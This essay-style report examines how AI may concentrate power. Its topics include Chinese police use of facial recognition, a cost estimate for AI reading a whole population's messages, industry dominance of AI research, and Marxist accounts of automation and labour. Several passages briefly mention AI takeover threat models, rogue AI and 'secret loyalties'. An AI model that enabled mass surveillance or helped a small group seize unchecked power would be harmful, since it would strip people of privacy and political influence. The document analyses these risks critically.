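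The researchers compared each prefecture, an administrative area below a province, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Because something else, such as a change in the local economy, might have raised both, the researchers also looked at unrest that depended on the weather. Thunder or heavy rain can affect whether people gather to protest, but it gives the police no direct reason to buy software. This unrest also led to purchases, with a larger estimated effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

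The technology's effect on unrest is harder to measure, because the police buy more facial recognition where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that usually favors unrest, and tested whether it led to less unrest where the police already had more AI. An increase of one standard deviation in police AI weakened the weather's effect by about a quarter. The reduction was at least half where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone made no measurable difference. AI bought by public bodies such as schools and hospitals had no clear effect either, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects well-run local governments.

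The one-quarter figure is uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from almost no effect to about half. The study concerns local disputes, not a movement that threatened the government, and the researchers do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

Within two years of its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly 49%. Many of these were for commercial customers. Companies also became three times as likely to begin exporting. Police contracts bring in money and can give a company access to government data, and the company can use what it learns from that data in products for shops and offices. Whittaker's argument that surveillance produces AI fits these companies better than it fits chatbot makers.

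Governments have paid for useful inventions before, and Beraja and colleagues compare their case with Soviet aerospace and the chemical industry of imperial Germany. But their findings on police hiring bear on what AI changes. A year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. The police still needed people to interpret what the software found, but they needed fewer to look for it on the streets.

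### What it would cost to read everyone's messages

Surveillance used to require many people. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 and about 189,000 unofficial informers, according to the Stasi Records Archive in Berlin. In a country of about 16.4 million people, one in 180 worked for the Stasi full time, and about one in 59 was either an employee or an informer.

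Suppose a government today wanted to read every message a population of that size wrote. If each person wrote 50 messages of 20 words each day, the total would be 16.4 billion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so the government would need about 137,000 readers on duty every day, about 50% more than the Stasi's entire staff.

An AI model could do the same reading. A thousand words come to about 1,300 tokens. If the model read 3,000 tokens per person per day, to leave room for instructions and some earlier messages, and wrote a 100-token note on each person, it would read 49.2 billion tokens a day and write 1.64 billion. In 2024, GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. In 2025, Google charged $0.10 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model.

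| Cost | At GPT-4o prices | At Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite prices |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, per day | $123,000 | $4,920 |
| Writing, per day | $16,400 | $656 |
| Total per year | $50.9 million | $2.0 million |
| Per inhabitant per year | $3.10 | $0.12 |

Paying 91,000 employees $30,000 each would cost $2.7 billion a year, more than fifty times the higher estimate. Even a model ten times as expensive as GPT-4o would cost less than a fifth of that payroll. For a country of 1.4 billion people, the cost would be about $170 million to $4.3 billion a year.

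These sums leave out intercepting and storing the messages, and encryption like Signal's would keep a government from reading them unless it could get into people's phones. If the model wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, the police would also have 16,400 false leads a day to sort through. A better model could recheck them, but a government that cared about arresting the right people would still need investigators, though one that only wanted to frighten everybody might not mind the errors.

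Besides reporting what they heard, the Stasi's informers befriended dissidents, spread rumors about them and set members of opposition groups against each other. AI systems that can hold a convincing conversation could take over some of this work online, but not in person.

### What depends on removing the watchers

Most of what Zuboff describes is older than AI. Rulers opened letters long before computers, and shops and lenders kept files on customers. Advertisers wanted to steer people before they could track them. In the Chinese purchases that Beraja and colleagues studied, the police were responding to unrest, which is an equally old motive. Phones and online services greatly increased the amount of data, but in the 2000s and 2010s companies and governments collected far more than anyone could read.

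Human attention used to limit surveillance. The Stasi had to choose whom to watch closely, and most people's letters and calls got little scrutiny because nobody had the time. Before language models, computers could search every message for particular words, but they missed hints, irony and nicknames. A language model can follow a conversation and summarize it, so a government no longer has to decide in advance whom to watch closely.

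Surveillance could stop needing large numbers of human readers long before AI can replace people entirely, because existing models can read messages in bulk if they have access to them. Automating this work would also remove many of the people who might warn a suspect or leak a file to a newspaper. Laws against opening mail without a warrant are a familiar remedy, and encryption is a technical one. Both become more important when the cost of hiring readers no longer limits surveillance that the law allows.

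Surveillance is only part of control, however. The Stasi knew a great deal about the East German opposition, and the government fell anyway. Cheap surveillance might let a ruler identify the organizers of a protest before it began, but he would still need police willing to arrest them.

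## How industry came to control AI research, and what AI ethics scholars said about it

The companies that collect the most data about people also employ many of the researchers who could tell the public what AI does with it. AI ethics scholars, who study how AI systems affect people and who is responsible for the results, wrote about this well before power concentration and gradual disempowerment appeared in lists of catastrophic risks. If they had already made the same claims, the continuity critique is right that only the names are new.

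### How researchers moved into companies

Before 2012, most AI researchers used ordinary computer chips, so a professor with a good idea could compete with any company. Then a University of Toronto team won a major image recognition contest using graphics cards, and other researchers copied the method. The computing power used to train the best-known AI models had been doubling about every two years, but it began doubling every 3.4 months. DeepMind spent an estimated $35 million training AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. By comparison, the world's largest robotics lab, at Carnegie Mellon University, had an annual budget of $90 million.

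Companies could also pay more. Some offered AI scientists millions of dollars a year, and large companies hired 180 professors away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Those who moved could use chips and private data that no university had, so even researchers who cared little about salary had a reason to go.

Ahmed and Wahed (2020) gathered these figures in *The De-democratization of AI* and tested whether the change in 2012 had pushed universities out. They counted 171,394 papers at 57 leading computer science conferences. Ten were AI conferences, and the other 47 covered subjects where graphics chips mattered much less. They used the 47 to estimate how many papers each kind of institution would have published at the AI conferences without the 2012 breakthrough. Large technology companies published 44 more papers per conference per year than estimated, and the world's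 top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201st to 300th published about 14 fewer, and those ranked 301st to 500th published about six fewer.

The method showed no effect when Ahmed and Wahed applied it to software engineering conferences, or when they moved the breakthrough date to 2009. Something that happened in 2012 therefore probably caused the split. The evidence that computing power was the main cause is weaker. They measure it with a single figure per year for the whole field, so they can't separate the effect of chips from that of salaries or data, which also increasingly favored companies.

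In a 2023 *Science* article, summarized in MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, the same two researchers and Neil Thompson of MIT reported that the share of new AI PhDs in North America who went to companies rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021, when their models were on average 29 times as big as those from universities. US civilian agencies budgeted $1.5 billion for AI in 2021, as much as Google's parent company had spent on DeepMind alone in 2019.

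Companies have kept their lead in building models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, counts 87 notable models from companies in 2025 and one from a university. But universities wrote 68% of AI papers in 2024, and companies only 11%. Companies also wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2022 and just six of those of 2024. This drop may not mean that companies are retreating from research. The six must leave out some papers that company researchers wrote with people elsewhere, since Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers. Companies may also be publishing less of what they know. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

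The movement of AI graduates into industry may be reversing. According to *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a third-party summary of the Stanford survey, the number of new AI PhDs in the US and Canada rose 22% from 2022 to 2024, and the additional graduates took jobs in universities. These graduates will still have to study the most capable models from outside, without knowing how the companies trained them.

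### How money affects which questions get asked

Although companies dominate AI research, they directly fund only a small share of outside work. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that 0.6% of AI papers had industry funding in 1998, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Governments and nonprofit organizations remained the main funders.

A company can influence a field without funding most of it, though. Research on social media depends on many of the same companies for data. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports that half of the high-profile papers in that field have links to the industry, although only about a fifth of the authors do. A tenth of the authors account for 79% of the industry's funding and collaboration, measured in years. Companies can also make a subject harder to study. Tech Policy Press' *How Information Asymmetry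 Inhibits Efforts for Big Tech Accountability* describes how X, formerly Twitter, restricted academics' access to its data and charged $42,000 a month for its business service, and how Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts.

Money can bias a field even if every published result is true. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Tech Policy Press' *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma and Oil Tactics* says that much of the research tobacco companies paid for passed peer review, but the companies influenced which questions scientists asked. A scientist could do honest work on inherited causes of cancer, and the industry would benefit because the work wasn't about cigarettes.

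*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar pattern in AI safety, where company researchers focus more on work before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, than on problems that appear in use, such as bias. Companies have a commercial reason to want a model that follows instructions, but less reason to pay for a study of whom it harms when it works as they intended.

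Critics inside a company can also lose their jobs. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after managers asked her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or take her name off it. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. The same month, Reuters reported that Google had told some of its scientists to take a positive tone in their papers.

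Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, looked for signs of corporate influence in the research itself. They chose 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, published in 2008–09 and 2018–19, and labeled more than 3,500 sentences by the qualities the writers praised. Performance came up in 96 papers and efficiency in 84. No paper mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. Sixty-eight did not mention any societal need the work might meet, and only two mentioned that it could do harm. Over the decade, the share of papers with at least one company author rose from 24% to 55%.

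Birhane and colleagues conclude that the field's values help centralize power, but their counts don't show that companies introduced those values. Only two of the 100 papers mentioned harm, so nearly all the older papers must have ignored it, and three-quarters of the older papers had no company author. Computer scientists were paying little attention to social effects before companies hired so many of them. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) found that company papers do discuss social questions, but that few papers of any kind disclosed conflicts of interest.

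### What AI ethics scholars said about power

In 2019 Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had been chief AI scientist at Google's cloud division, helped write a proposal for the US government to invest $120 billion in AI research, education and business over ten years. VentureBeat's *AI ethics is all about power* reports her warning that unless people took care and shared the gains, AI would concentrate wealth and power in "the elite few" and leave most of the world poor, powerless and without a sense of purpose. Her warning covers much of both power concentration and gradual disempowerment.

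Pratyusha Kalluri, one of the researchers who studied the 100 papers, argued in a 2020 article for *Nature* that people can stretch words like "good" and "fair" to fit almost any AI system, and that they should instead ask how a system shifts power. By that test, a face recognition system that works equally well on every race can still be objectionable, because it gives the police more power over everyone they watch.

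Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, traced AI back to its raw materials in her book *Atlas of AI* (2021). She told Hao (2021), in *Stop talking about AI ethics. It's time to talk about power*, that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent", because it comes from minerals, human labor and the things people say and photograph. Whittaker (2021) argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* that because AI depends on the data and computing power of a few companies, anyone who relies on it gives those companies power, including the universities that want to study it. She compared the companies with the US military during the Cold War, which shaped academic research and punished scientists who dissented.

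In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the website of fast.ai, Howard's research and teaching group. They argued that the greatest risks from technology have come from the people who control it and use it "to accumulate power and wealth." A "rogue human" with AI's help could, in their view, probably do the same harm as a rogue AI, and much sooner. They added that the executives who had signed were best placed to gain such power, and that the regulations those executives wanted could strengthen their position.

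### What the 2025 work added

The main works on gradual disempowerment and power concentration came out two years later. The table compares their claims with the earlier ones.

| Claim | AI ethics scholars, 2019–2023 | Work from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A few companies direct AI and gain power from it | Whittaker, Lazar and colleagues | 80,000 Hours |
| The public cannot hold them to account | Kalluri, Whittaker | 80,000 Hours |
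| Most people could end up powerless | Li | Both works |
| People could lose influence without anyone planning it | Not a central claim | Kulveit and colleagues |
| The powerful could stop needing human labor | Not a central claim | Both works |
| The result could be permanent | Not a central claim | Both works |

Ethics scholars were clearly the first to write about corporate control and lost accountability. Hadshar described her profile in *New 80k problem profile* as "one of the only write-ups there is on this overall risk". That is fair if the risk is the whole path from cheap AI workers to a small group with unchecked power over everyone, but too generous if the risk is that AI gives its owners power over other people, which ethics scholars had been writing about for years.

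The later writers seem to have come to the subject through different reading. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), an earlier version of their paper, Kulveit and colleagues say they generalize work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on AI and inequality, and by Levin Brinkmann and colleagues on AI and culture. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts their scenario with the abrupt AI takeovers that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom described. *AI-enabled power grabs*, an earlier page on the career-advice site 80,000 Hours, recommends reading about coups, stable totalitarianism and deceptive language models. The idea of a slow loss of influence was more surprising to readers of Bostrom than to readers of Kalluri. If two groups with different reading arrived at the same worry about who controls AI, the worry is more credible, but the later group can't claim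 to have discovered it.

Full replacement of workers is a real difference, but the ethics scholars often argued that AI continues to depend on human labor. Crawford emphasized how much of it AI needs. Lossin and Resnikoff (2024), in *AI Isn't a Radical Technology*, describe French supermarkets that installed an AI system to spot shoplifters. The "AI" was actually hundreds of people in Madagascar who watched the video for about €100 a month. If AI always needs workers like these, its owners will always depend on somebody, so the dependence argument holds only if that need ends.

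But the ideas of full replacement and permanence both predate 2025. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in *Homo Deus* (2016) that once most people lose their economic and military usefulness, the political and economic system may stop valuing them. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan argued that new technology could help a totalitarian regime survive the death of its leader, when such regimes often change. The 2025 writers combined these ideas with growing evidence that AI could do people's jobs, and gave reasons why each loss of influence would make the next one harder to resist.

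### Present companies and hypothetical systems

Some critics think the newer work does something worse than rename old problems, because it shifts attention from existing companies to hypothetical systems. AlgorithmWatch, a European organization that investigates automated decisions, made a broad version of this argument in September 2025. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to predictions of superintelligence and to longtermism, which they define as the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions.

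Loi and colleagues object partly to the arithmetic used to prioritize preventing a future catastrophe. Suppose that a catastrophe would prevent a trillion future lives and that a policy lowers its probability by one percentage point. The policy then saves ten billion lives on average, more than the number of people alive today. By this reasoning, it matters more than addressing any present injustice. Loi and colleagues reply that the one percent is a guess about something that has never happened, and that the calculation leaves out rights and dignity because they can't be quantified. They add that focusing on a distant catastrophe is convenient for AI companies because it threatens neither their current products nor their profits. They point to $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy gave to safety research focused on alignment.

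This argument is hard to apply to power concentration, because Loi and colleagues themselves want more attention to "imbalances of power between corporations, governments, and affected communities". They also complain that longtermists neglect a path to disaster in which human rights violations lead to the erosion of democracy, and then to a society that can't respond to grave threats. Kulveit and colleagues describe something close to that path. Loi and colleagues also note that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, one of the works they criticize, lists AI-enabled autocracy among its great challenges.

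Their complaint about speculation is harder to answer, because it applies most strongly to what the newer work added. Nobody has observed full replacement, or a regime that AI made permanent. The claim of permanence also adds the most to the estimated harm, since a permanent dictatorship would harm every later generation rather than the two harmed by one that lasts forty years. Someone who distrusts such estimates can accept everything Whittaker wrote about the companies and still reject the argument for treating their power as an existential risk.

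Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that governments pass only so many laws and researchers can't study every danger, so a focus on extinction takes effort from other problems. These include AI's effect on workers and its misuse by authoritarian governments. Work on power concentration is about both, so it could take attention from them only by making people think about later versions of the same problems. Researchers have run experiments to test whether talk of extreme risks distracts people in this way.

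Defenders can reply that both literatures warn about the same actors. The abstract of Hadshar's profile warns about AI's "creators, or others who control it", much as Lazar and colleagues warned about the executives who signed the extinction statement. Hadshar also calls today's concentration of power a problem in its own right. A rule requiring AI companies to open their models to outside auditors would help both scholars who study bias now and those who fear secret loyalties later. 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now instead of working on it directly, partly because badly executed plans could backfire, so it is doing little to draw people away from other campaigns. AI ethics scholars have kept working on present companies in any case. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), for instance, maps how the industry interferes with regulation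 and how governments go along with it.

The reply works less well for gradual disempowerment, because there may be nobody to blame. Each company that replaces staff and each ministry that automates decisions might have a reasonable excuse. Auditors and courts can find out whether a company broke a rule, but people might lose their influence even if every company follows the rules.

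## How machines change the control of work: Marx, Braverman and later accounts

A factory owner who buys a machine breaks no rule, but workers can still lose much of their say over pay and hours as a result. Karl Marx, the nineteenth-century German critic of capitalism, described how this happened in British industry, and later Marxists have extended his account to offices, warehouses and AI. If Marx and these later writers already made the dependence argument, it is much older than the recent lists of AI risks.

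### Machinery against strikes

Marx, in *Capital Volume One* (1867), called machinery "the most powerful weapon for repressing strikes." He cited testimony that James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, gave to an official commission on trade unions. After long strikes by engineering workers in 1851, Nasmyth brought in automatic machine tools, which let a boy supervise work that had once required a skilled mechanic. He cut the number of adult men he employed from 1,500 to 750, and his profits rose considerably. Marx ranked the self-acting mule first among such inventions. This spinning machine let mill owners dismiss most of the men and keep adolescents and children. Andrew Ure, who praised the factory system, welcomed the mule because it would "restore order among the industrious classes."

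A machine also weakens the bargaining position of workers who keep their jobs. The people it displaces look for work elsewhere, and employers who can choose among many applicants have less reason to raise wages. Marx called the unemployed and half-employed the industrial reserve army.

Marx disagreed with the many economists of his time who argued that a machine frees the money that used to pay wages, and that employers will use this money to hire the same workers again. He gave the example of a carpet factory that employs 100 people at £30 a year each. If the owner dismisses 50 of them and spends their £1,500 in wages on a machine, no money is left to hire anyone. If the machine costs only £1,000, the owner can use the remaining £500 to hire back at most 16 of the 50. The mechanics who build the machine earn some of the money, but there are fewer of them than dismissed carpet makers.

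Marx did not claim that machines must reduce total employment. Mills that spin more need more cotton and coal, and he noted that the growth of English factories had enormously increased the number of miners. By his figures, the cotton industry added 1.6 million spindles between 1861 and 1868 and lost about 50,000 workers, or 11% of its workforce. But the American Civil War had cut off much of the industry's cotton in those years, and the industry still employed 6% more people in 1868 than in 1857.

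Marx's notebooks of 1857 and 1858 include a passage, now known as the "Fragment on Machines," that describes how owners also acquire workers' knowledge. An employer divides a craft into small steps, which become regular enough for a machine to do. A weaver could take her skill to another employer, but once the skill is in the machine, it belongs to whoever owns the machine. The worker now stands beside the process as its "watchman and regulator." Marx called the knowledge behind such machines the "general intellect," and wrote that owners benefit from scientific progress free of charge.

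He expected this to undermine capitalism. Once output depends more on science than on hours worked, he argued, hours can no longer measure wealth, and everyone could have more free time. The passage is popular with people who write about automation because of this optimism. However, *Marx against Marx* (Spence, 2019) argues that the passage is mainly about machinery as a form of capital, not the general intellect, and is out of step with most of Marx's thought.

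### Paying for skill by the hour

Employers can gain from dividing up work even before they buy a machine. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical computers, explained why in 1832. Someone who makes a whole product must be skilled enough for its hardest step, so the employer pays for that skill even during the easier steps. If different people do different steps, the employer can buy only as much skill as each step needs. Pasquinelli (2025) quotes this argument in *Vectors for Workers*, a lecture on theories of automation.

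Suppose a cabinet takes ten hours to make. Design takes one hour and requires a cabinetmaker who earns $50 an hour. Cutting and joining take three hours, and someone who earns $30 an hour could do them. Sanding and packing take six hours, and someone who earns $15 an hour could do those.

| Step | Hours | One cabinetmaker does everything | A team divides the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 | $50 | $50 |
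| Cutting and joining | 3 | $150 | $90 |
| Sanding and packing | 6 | $300 | $90 |
| Total | 10 | $500 | $230 |

The cost falls by 54%, although nobody works faster. In a workshop of 100 people, only ten now need a cabinetmaker's skill. The other 90 are easier to replace, so they have less bargaining power, and few of them could leave and set up their own workshop.

The example also shows that saving money is different from gaining control. A machine that sanded and packed each cabinet for $6 would save the owner $84. Software that designed it for $1 would save only $49, but the owner would no longer depend on the ten people who understand the whole product.

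Computing grew out of this way of dividing work. The French engineer Gaspard de Prony organized the calculation of mathematical tables so that most of his staff only had to add and subtract. Babbage then designed a machine, the Difference Engine, to do that adding and subtracting.

Harry Braverman, an American metalworker who became a publisher, gave the Babbage principle its name in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He applied it to the methods of Frederick Taylor, an engineer who advised American factories around 1900. Taylor told managers to collect what their workers knew, turn it into rules, move "all possible brain work" from the shop floor to a planning office, and give each worker written instructions a day in advance. Braverman argued that separating planning from execution makes labor cheaper and moves control to managers, because workers who only follow instructions can be paid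 less and can't easily tell their managers that a job needs more time.

The historian David Noble described a case in which companies could have automated without moving planning from the shop floor to an office. In the 1940s, engineers at General Electric found a way to record a skilled machinist's movements and have the machine tool repeat them. Industry instead adopted numerical control, in which someone in an office programs the tool. Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that managers preferred numerical control partly because it took decisions away from machinists. The US Air Force also paid for its development, so control over workers was not the only reason industry adopted it.

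### Why workers kept some power

The self-acting mule turned out to be a poor example of Marx's point. The economic historian William Lazonick showed in 1979 that the men who ran these machines in Lancashire kept their position for decades and built strong unions. Although the machine had removed much of the skill in spinning, mill owners still relied on these men to recruit and supervise their own assistants, which saved the cost of hiring managers.

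Braverman's book started a long debate about the labor process, the way employers organize and control work. The sociologist Michael Burawoy thought Braverman had left out workers' own part in it. In 1974, he took a job as a machine operator in an engine factory near Chicago, where he wanted to know why people worked as hard as they did. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), he explained that operators treated their bonus system as a game. They tried to produce up to 140% of the quota, took pride in managing it, and came to accept the rules by playing. An employer therefore needs workers' willingness as well as their time. To get it, the employer has to offer something, such as a bonus they can reach or a fair way to settle complaints, which an AI system doing the same work does not require.

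Economists have also disputed that machines generally reduce skill. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane compared the tasks in American jobs between 1960 and 1998. Computers replaced people in routine work, such as bookkeeping and repetitive assembly, but made people more productive at solving problems and dealing with others. They estimate that this change explains 60% of the growth in relative demand for college graduates from 1970 to 1998. Braverman was right about many clerks and machine operators, but he did not foresee how many jobs would require more education. His theory may fit AI better than it fit earlier computers, because AI can also do many tasks that nobody could reduce to a routine.

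Tightly organized production can even make small groups of workers more powerful. In 1998, about 9,200 workers at two General Motors parts plants in Flint, Michigan, went on strike for 54 days. They had no rare skills, but other plants depended on their parts and the company kept few spares in stock, so it had to stop nearly all its assembly lines in North America.

### Software that manages workers and learns from them

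In algorithmic management, software does part of a manager's job, such as assigning tasks, measuring performance or issuing warnings. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 managers in six countries for *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (2025). It found that 90% of the American companies used at least one such tool, compared with 79% of those in four European countries and 40% of those in Japan. The OECD defined the tools broadly, so these figures include much software that leaves the decisions to a person.

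Amazon fired about 300 full-time workers at a Baltimore warehouse for low productivity in a little over a year, according to documents that The Verge published in 2019. Its software tracked how fast each person worked and how long they paused, and it could issue warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input. Amazon said supervisors could override it. Taylor's planning office needed clerks with stopwatches to gather such information, but Amazon's software collected it from the scanners workers already used.

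Pasquinelli (2023), in *The Automation of General Intelligence*, argues that ride-hailing and delivery companies replace managers with software while multiplying insecure jobs, so the robot replaces "the master, not the worker." But the supervisors in his example were employees too, and Uber's owners still receive the profit. The owners also no longer need a dispatcher who might take a driver's side.

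His broader claim is that AI copies the collective work of a whole society. A loom reproduces one fixed arrangement of tasks, while a large AI model can reproduce many, because developers train it on what millions of people have written, drawn and done. People also prepared much of the training material. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, labeled the pictures in ImageNet, the dataset used in the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition.

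In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond observed this kind of copying inside a company that sells business software. The company gradually gave its 5,172 customer support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled improved by around 30%, while the best gained little speed and their work got slightly worse. New agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

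The assistant had learned from past chats, including those of the company's best agents. It passed their methods on to beginners, but the company did not pay the best agents extra for supplying them. Marx's "Fragment" describes much the same transfer of skill from workers to owners. The Babbage principle implies that an employer who can get expert results from a beginner has less reason to pay for an expert.

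Other results fit Braverman's account less well. Agents could ignore the suggestions, customers asked for a manager less often, and fewer new agents quit. The study covers a period when the company still needed a person in every chat, so it can't show what happens to agents when the assistant works alone.

Programmers have since moved closer to that point. In The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?*, published in July 2026, Paolo Natali quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who wrote that coding agents had basically not worked before the previous December but could now complete long tasks. Natali also quotes an experienced engineer who calls himself "more like an AI manager." One agent writes the code, another tests it, and he reviews the result. His job resembles that of Marx's watchman, though he seemed proud of it.

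Natali worries that people in such jobs will lose them before they come to see themselves as a group that could form a union. The argument rests partly on one conversation, and American technology workers rarely joined unions before AI either. But Natali does identify a difference from the Flint strike, whose organizers could draw on a union that had existed for six decades.

Copying also limits what a strike can achieve, because workers can withhold future work but can't take back the records of what they have already done. People keep some leverage if an AI system needs a steady supply of new examples from them, but they lose it if the old examples are enough or the system can learn from its own attempts.

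### Whether profit needs people

Marx thought workers as a whole would always matter to capitalists because all profit came from their labor. In his theory, a product's value depends on the hours of human work normally needed to make it, including the work that went into the materials and machines. A machine only passes on the value of the labor that built it, but a worker can add more value than she costs to employ. The employer keeps the difference, which Marx called surplus value.

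Suppose a worker adds eight hours of value in a day and her wages buy goods worth five hours. Her employer gains the other three, so 1,000 such workers produce a surplus of 3,000 hours a day. Now suppose machines replace workers throughout the economy, leaving only ten of the 1,000. Those ten add 80 hours of value a day, so the surplus could not exceed 80 hours even if they worked for nothing. With no workers, the surplus would be zero, however many goods the machines made. One company can still profit by automating before its competitors, but not all companies can do so at once.

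This gives workers a strong position in theory. An owner can replace any one worker, but owners as a class can't do without workers, and the factories where workers are exploited also bring them together to resist. David Ricardo, an English economist who influenced Marx, was less sure that owners would keep needing workers. According to *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, he took the threat of technological unemployment much more seriously than Marx did.

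Marxists disagree about why machines should be unable to create value. In *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (2021), an essay in the Marxist magazine Cosmonaut, Ian Wright argues that humans have a unique kind of power. He writes in a later Cosmonaut essay that a machine can do particular things, whereas people can do anything that needs doing. Even if robot taxis could spot new business opportunities, people would still have to reprogram them, improve them or replace them with something better.

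Wright's argument depends on a limit that AI may not have. If an AI system could design the next generation of taxis, the difference he relies on would disappear. Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) objects that Marx never explained value by human creativity. He treated value as a specific economic concept and wrote that nature is also a source of useful things. On this reading, a more capable machine doesn't refute Marx's theory, but the theory also gives no reason to think owners will keep needing people to make useful things.

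Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff argue in *Inhuman Power* (2019) that AI could become a basic service like electricity, which every business takes for granted, and that its developers aim to give capital "unprecedented independence from labour." They accept that companies exaggerate automation to frighten workers and that much supposed AI relies on hidden, badly paid people. But they think critics who stress these hidden workers underestimate where the technology is going.

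Their third chapter considers AI with the full range of human abilities. According to Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, they use research on animals and the victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo over a Go champion to question Marx's belief that human work is special. They suggest that such AI might make humanity "outdated hardware" for capitalism. Dyer-Witheford told Justie, in *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, that the problem may be powerlessness more than joblessness, with people reduced to "a labor force without force." Early capitalism drove people off the land and into factories. He imagines the reverse, in which capitalism pushes workers aside and, over centuries, discards them.

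The labor theory of value is a poor guide to power if machines replace all human workers. Suppose one person owned robots that grew food, built houses and guarded the property. Because nobody would be working, the robots' output would contain no new value under the theory, and the owner's profit, measured in hours of human labor, would be zero. But the owner would still have the food, the houses and the guards, and people without robots would have nothing to offer in exchange.

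It better explains where capitalism ends. Companies now pay wages, and workers spend them on what companies sell. If owners paid no wages, most people could buy things only with savings, state support or income from shares in the machines. Owners might trade with one another or simply use what their robots made. That economy would lack the wage labor Marx saw as the basis of capitalism, so Chiang's view that fears about AI are really fears about capitalism would no longer describe it well.

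### Marxist accounts and the dependence argument

The dependence argument assumes only that owners and rulers have needed people to get things done, not that the labor theory of value is true. Marxist accounts overlap with it but often differ about who wins and what the losers can still do.

| Account | Who loses power | Who or what gains it | Cause | Means of resistance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
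| Marx | Workers, especially skilled ones | Owners | Machines replace skill and enlarge the reserve army | Strikes and revolution, because profit still needs labor |
| Braverman | Skilled workers and clerks | Managers, on behalf of owners | Managers separate planning from execution | Knowledge that managers have not yet captured |
| Pasquinelli | Workers and users | Companies that own AI | Models copy collective work and direct it | Resistance by the workers and users AI still relies on |
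| *Inhuman Power* | Eventually nearly everyone | Capital as a system | AI does both mental and physical work | Refusal now, but little after full replacement |
| Dependence argument | Workers, soldiers, officials and citizens | A small group of owners or rulers | The powerful no longer need their work or cooperation | Very little after full replacement |

Marx and the dependence argument agree closely about partial replacement, which needs no new theory. They differ on whether owners continue to depend on workers. In Marx's account, owners escape one group of workers by coming to rely on others. The power loom displaced hand weavers, but the mills needed machine tenders, mechanics and coal miners, and miners later became some of Britain's most effective strikers. Under full replacement, AI would also do the next group's work, so owners would no longer need workers. The dependence argument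 therefore describes the loss of a limit that Marx took for granted, though *Inhuman Power* had already described that loss in 2019.

*Inhuman Power* also anticipated part of the gradual disempowerment argument. It predicted that people would lose their place in the economy step by step as companies pursued profit, without anyone having to plan the result. Six years later, Kulveit and colleagues made a similar claim and extended it to culture and the state. The extension matters because people who have lost their jobs may still have votes and a government willing to tax the owners of the machines. Marxists tend to doubt that such a government would act against owners for long, but that is an argument about politics, separate from the theory of profit.

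The proposed remedies differ more than the diagnoses. Natali wants displaced workers to own part of the capital that replaces them, so that they would have an income even if nobody needed their work. Dyer-Witheford calls for refusal, and points to strikes by gig workers and protests by employees of technology companies. Refusal, unlike ownership, would have to come before machines fully replace workers.

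## How decisions pass from the public to experts and automated systems

Citizens who lose their jobs can still vote, but a vote has little effect on decisions that elected politicians no longer make. In a technocracy, decisions usually pass to experts or technical systems in stages. Politicians or officials declare that a problem is technical, so it seems to have a correct answer instead of requiring a choice between interests. The people who can process the relevant information then make the decision. Everyone else finds it hard to challenge, because doing so takes the same information and training.

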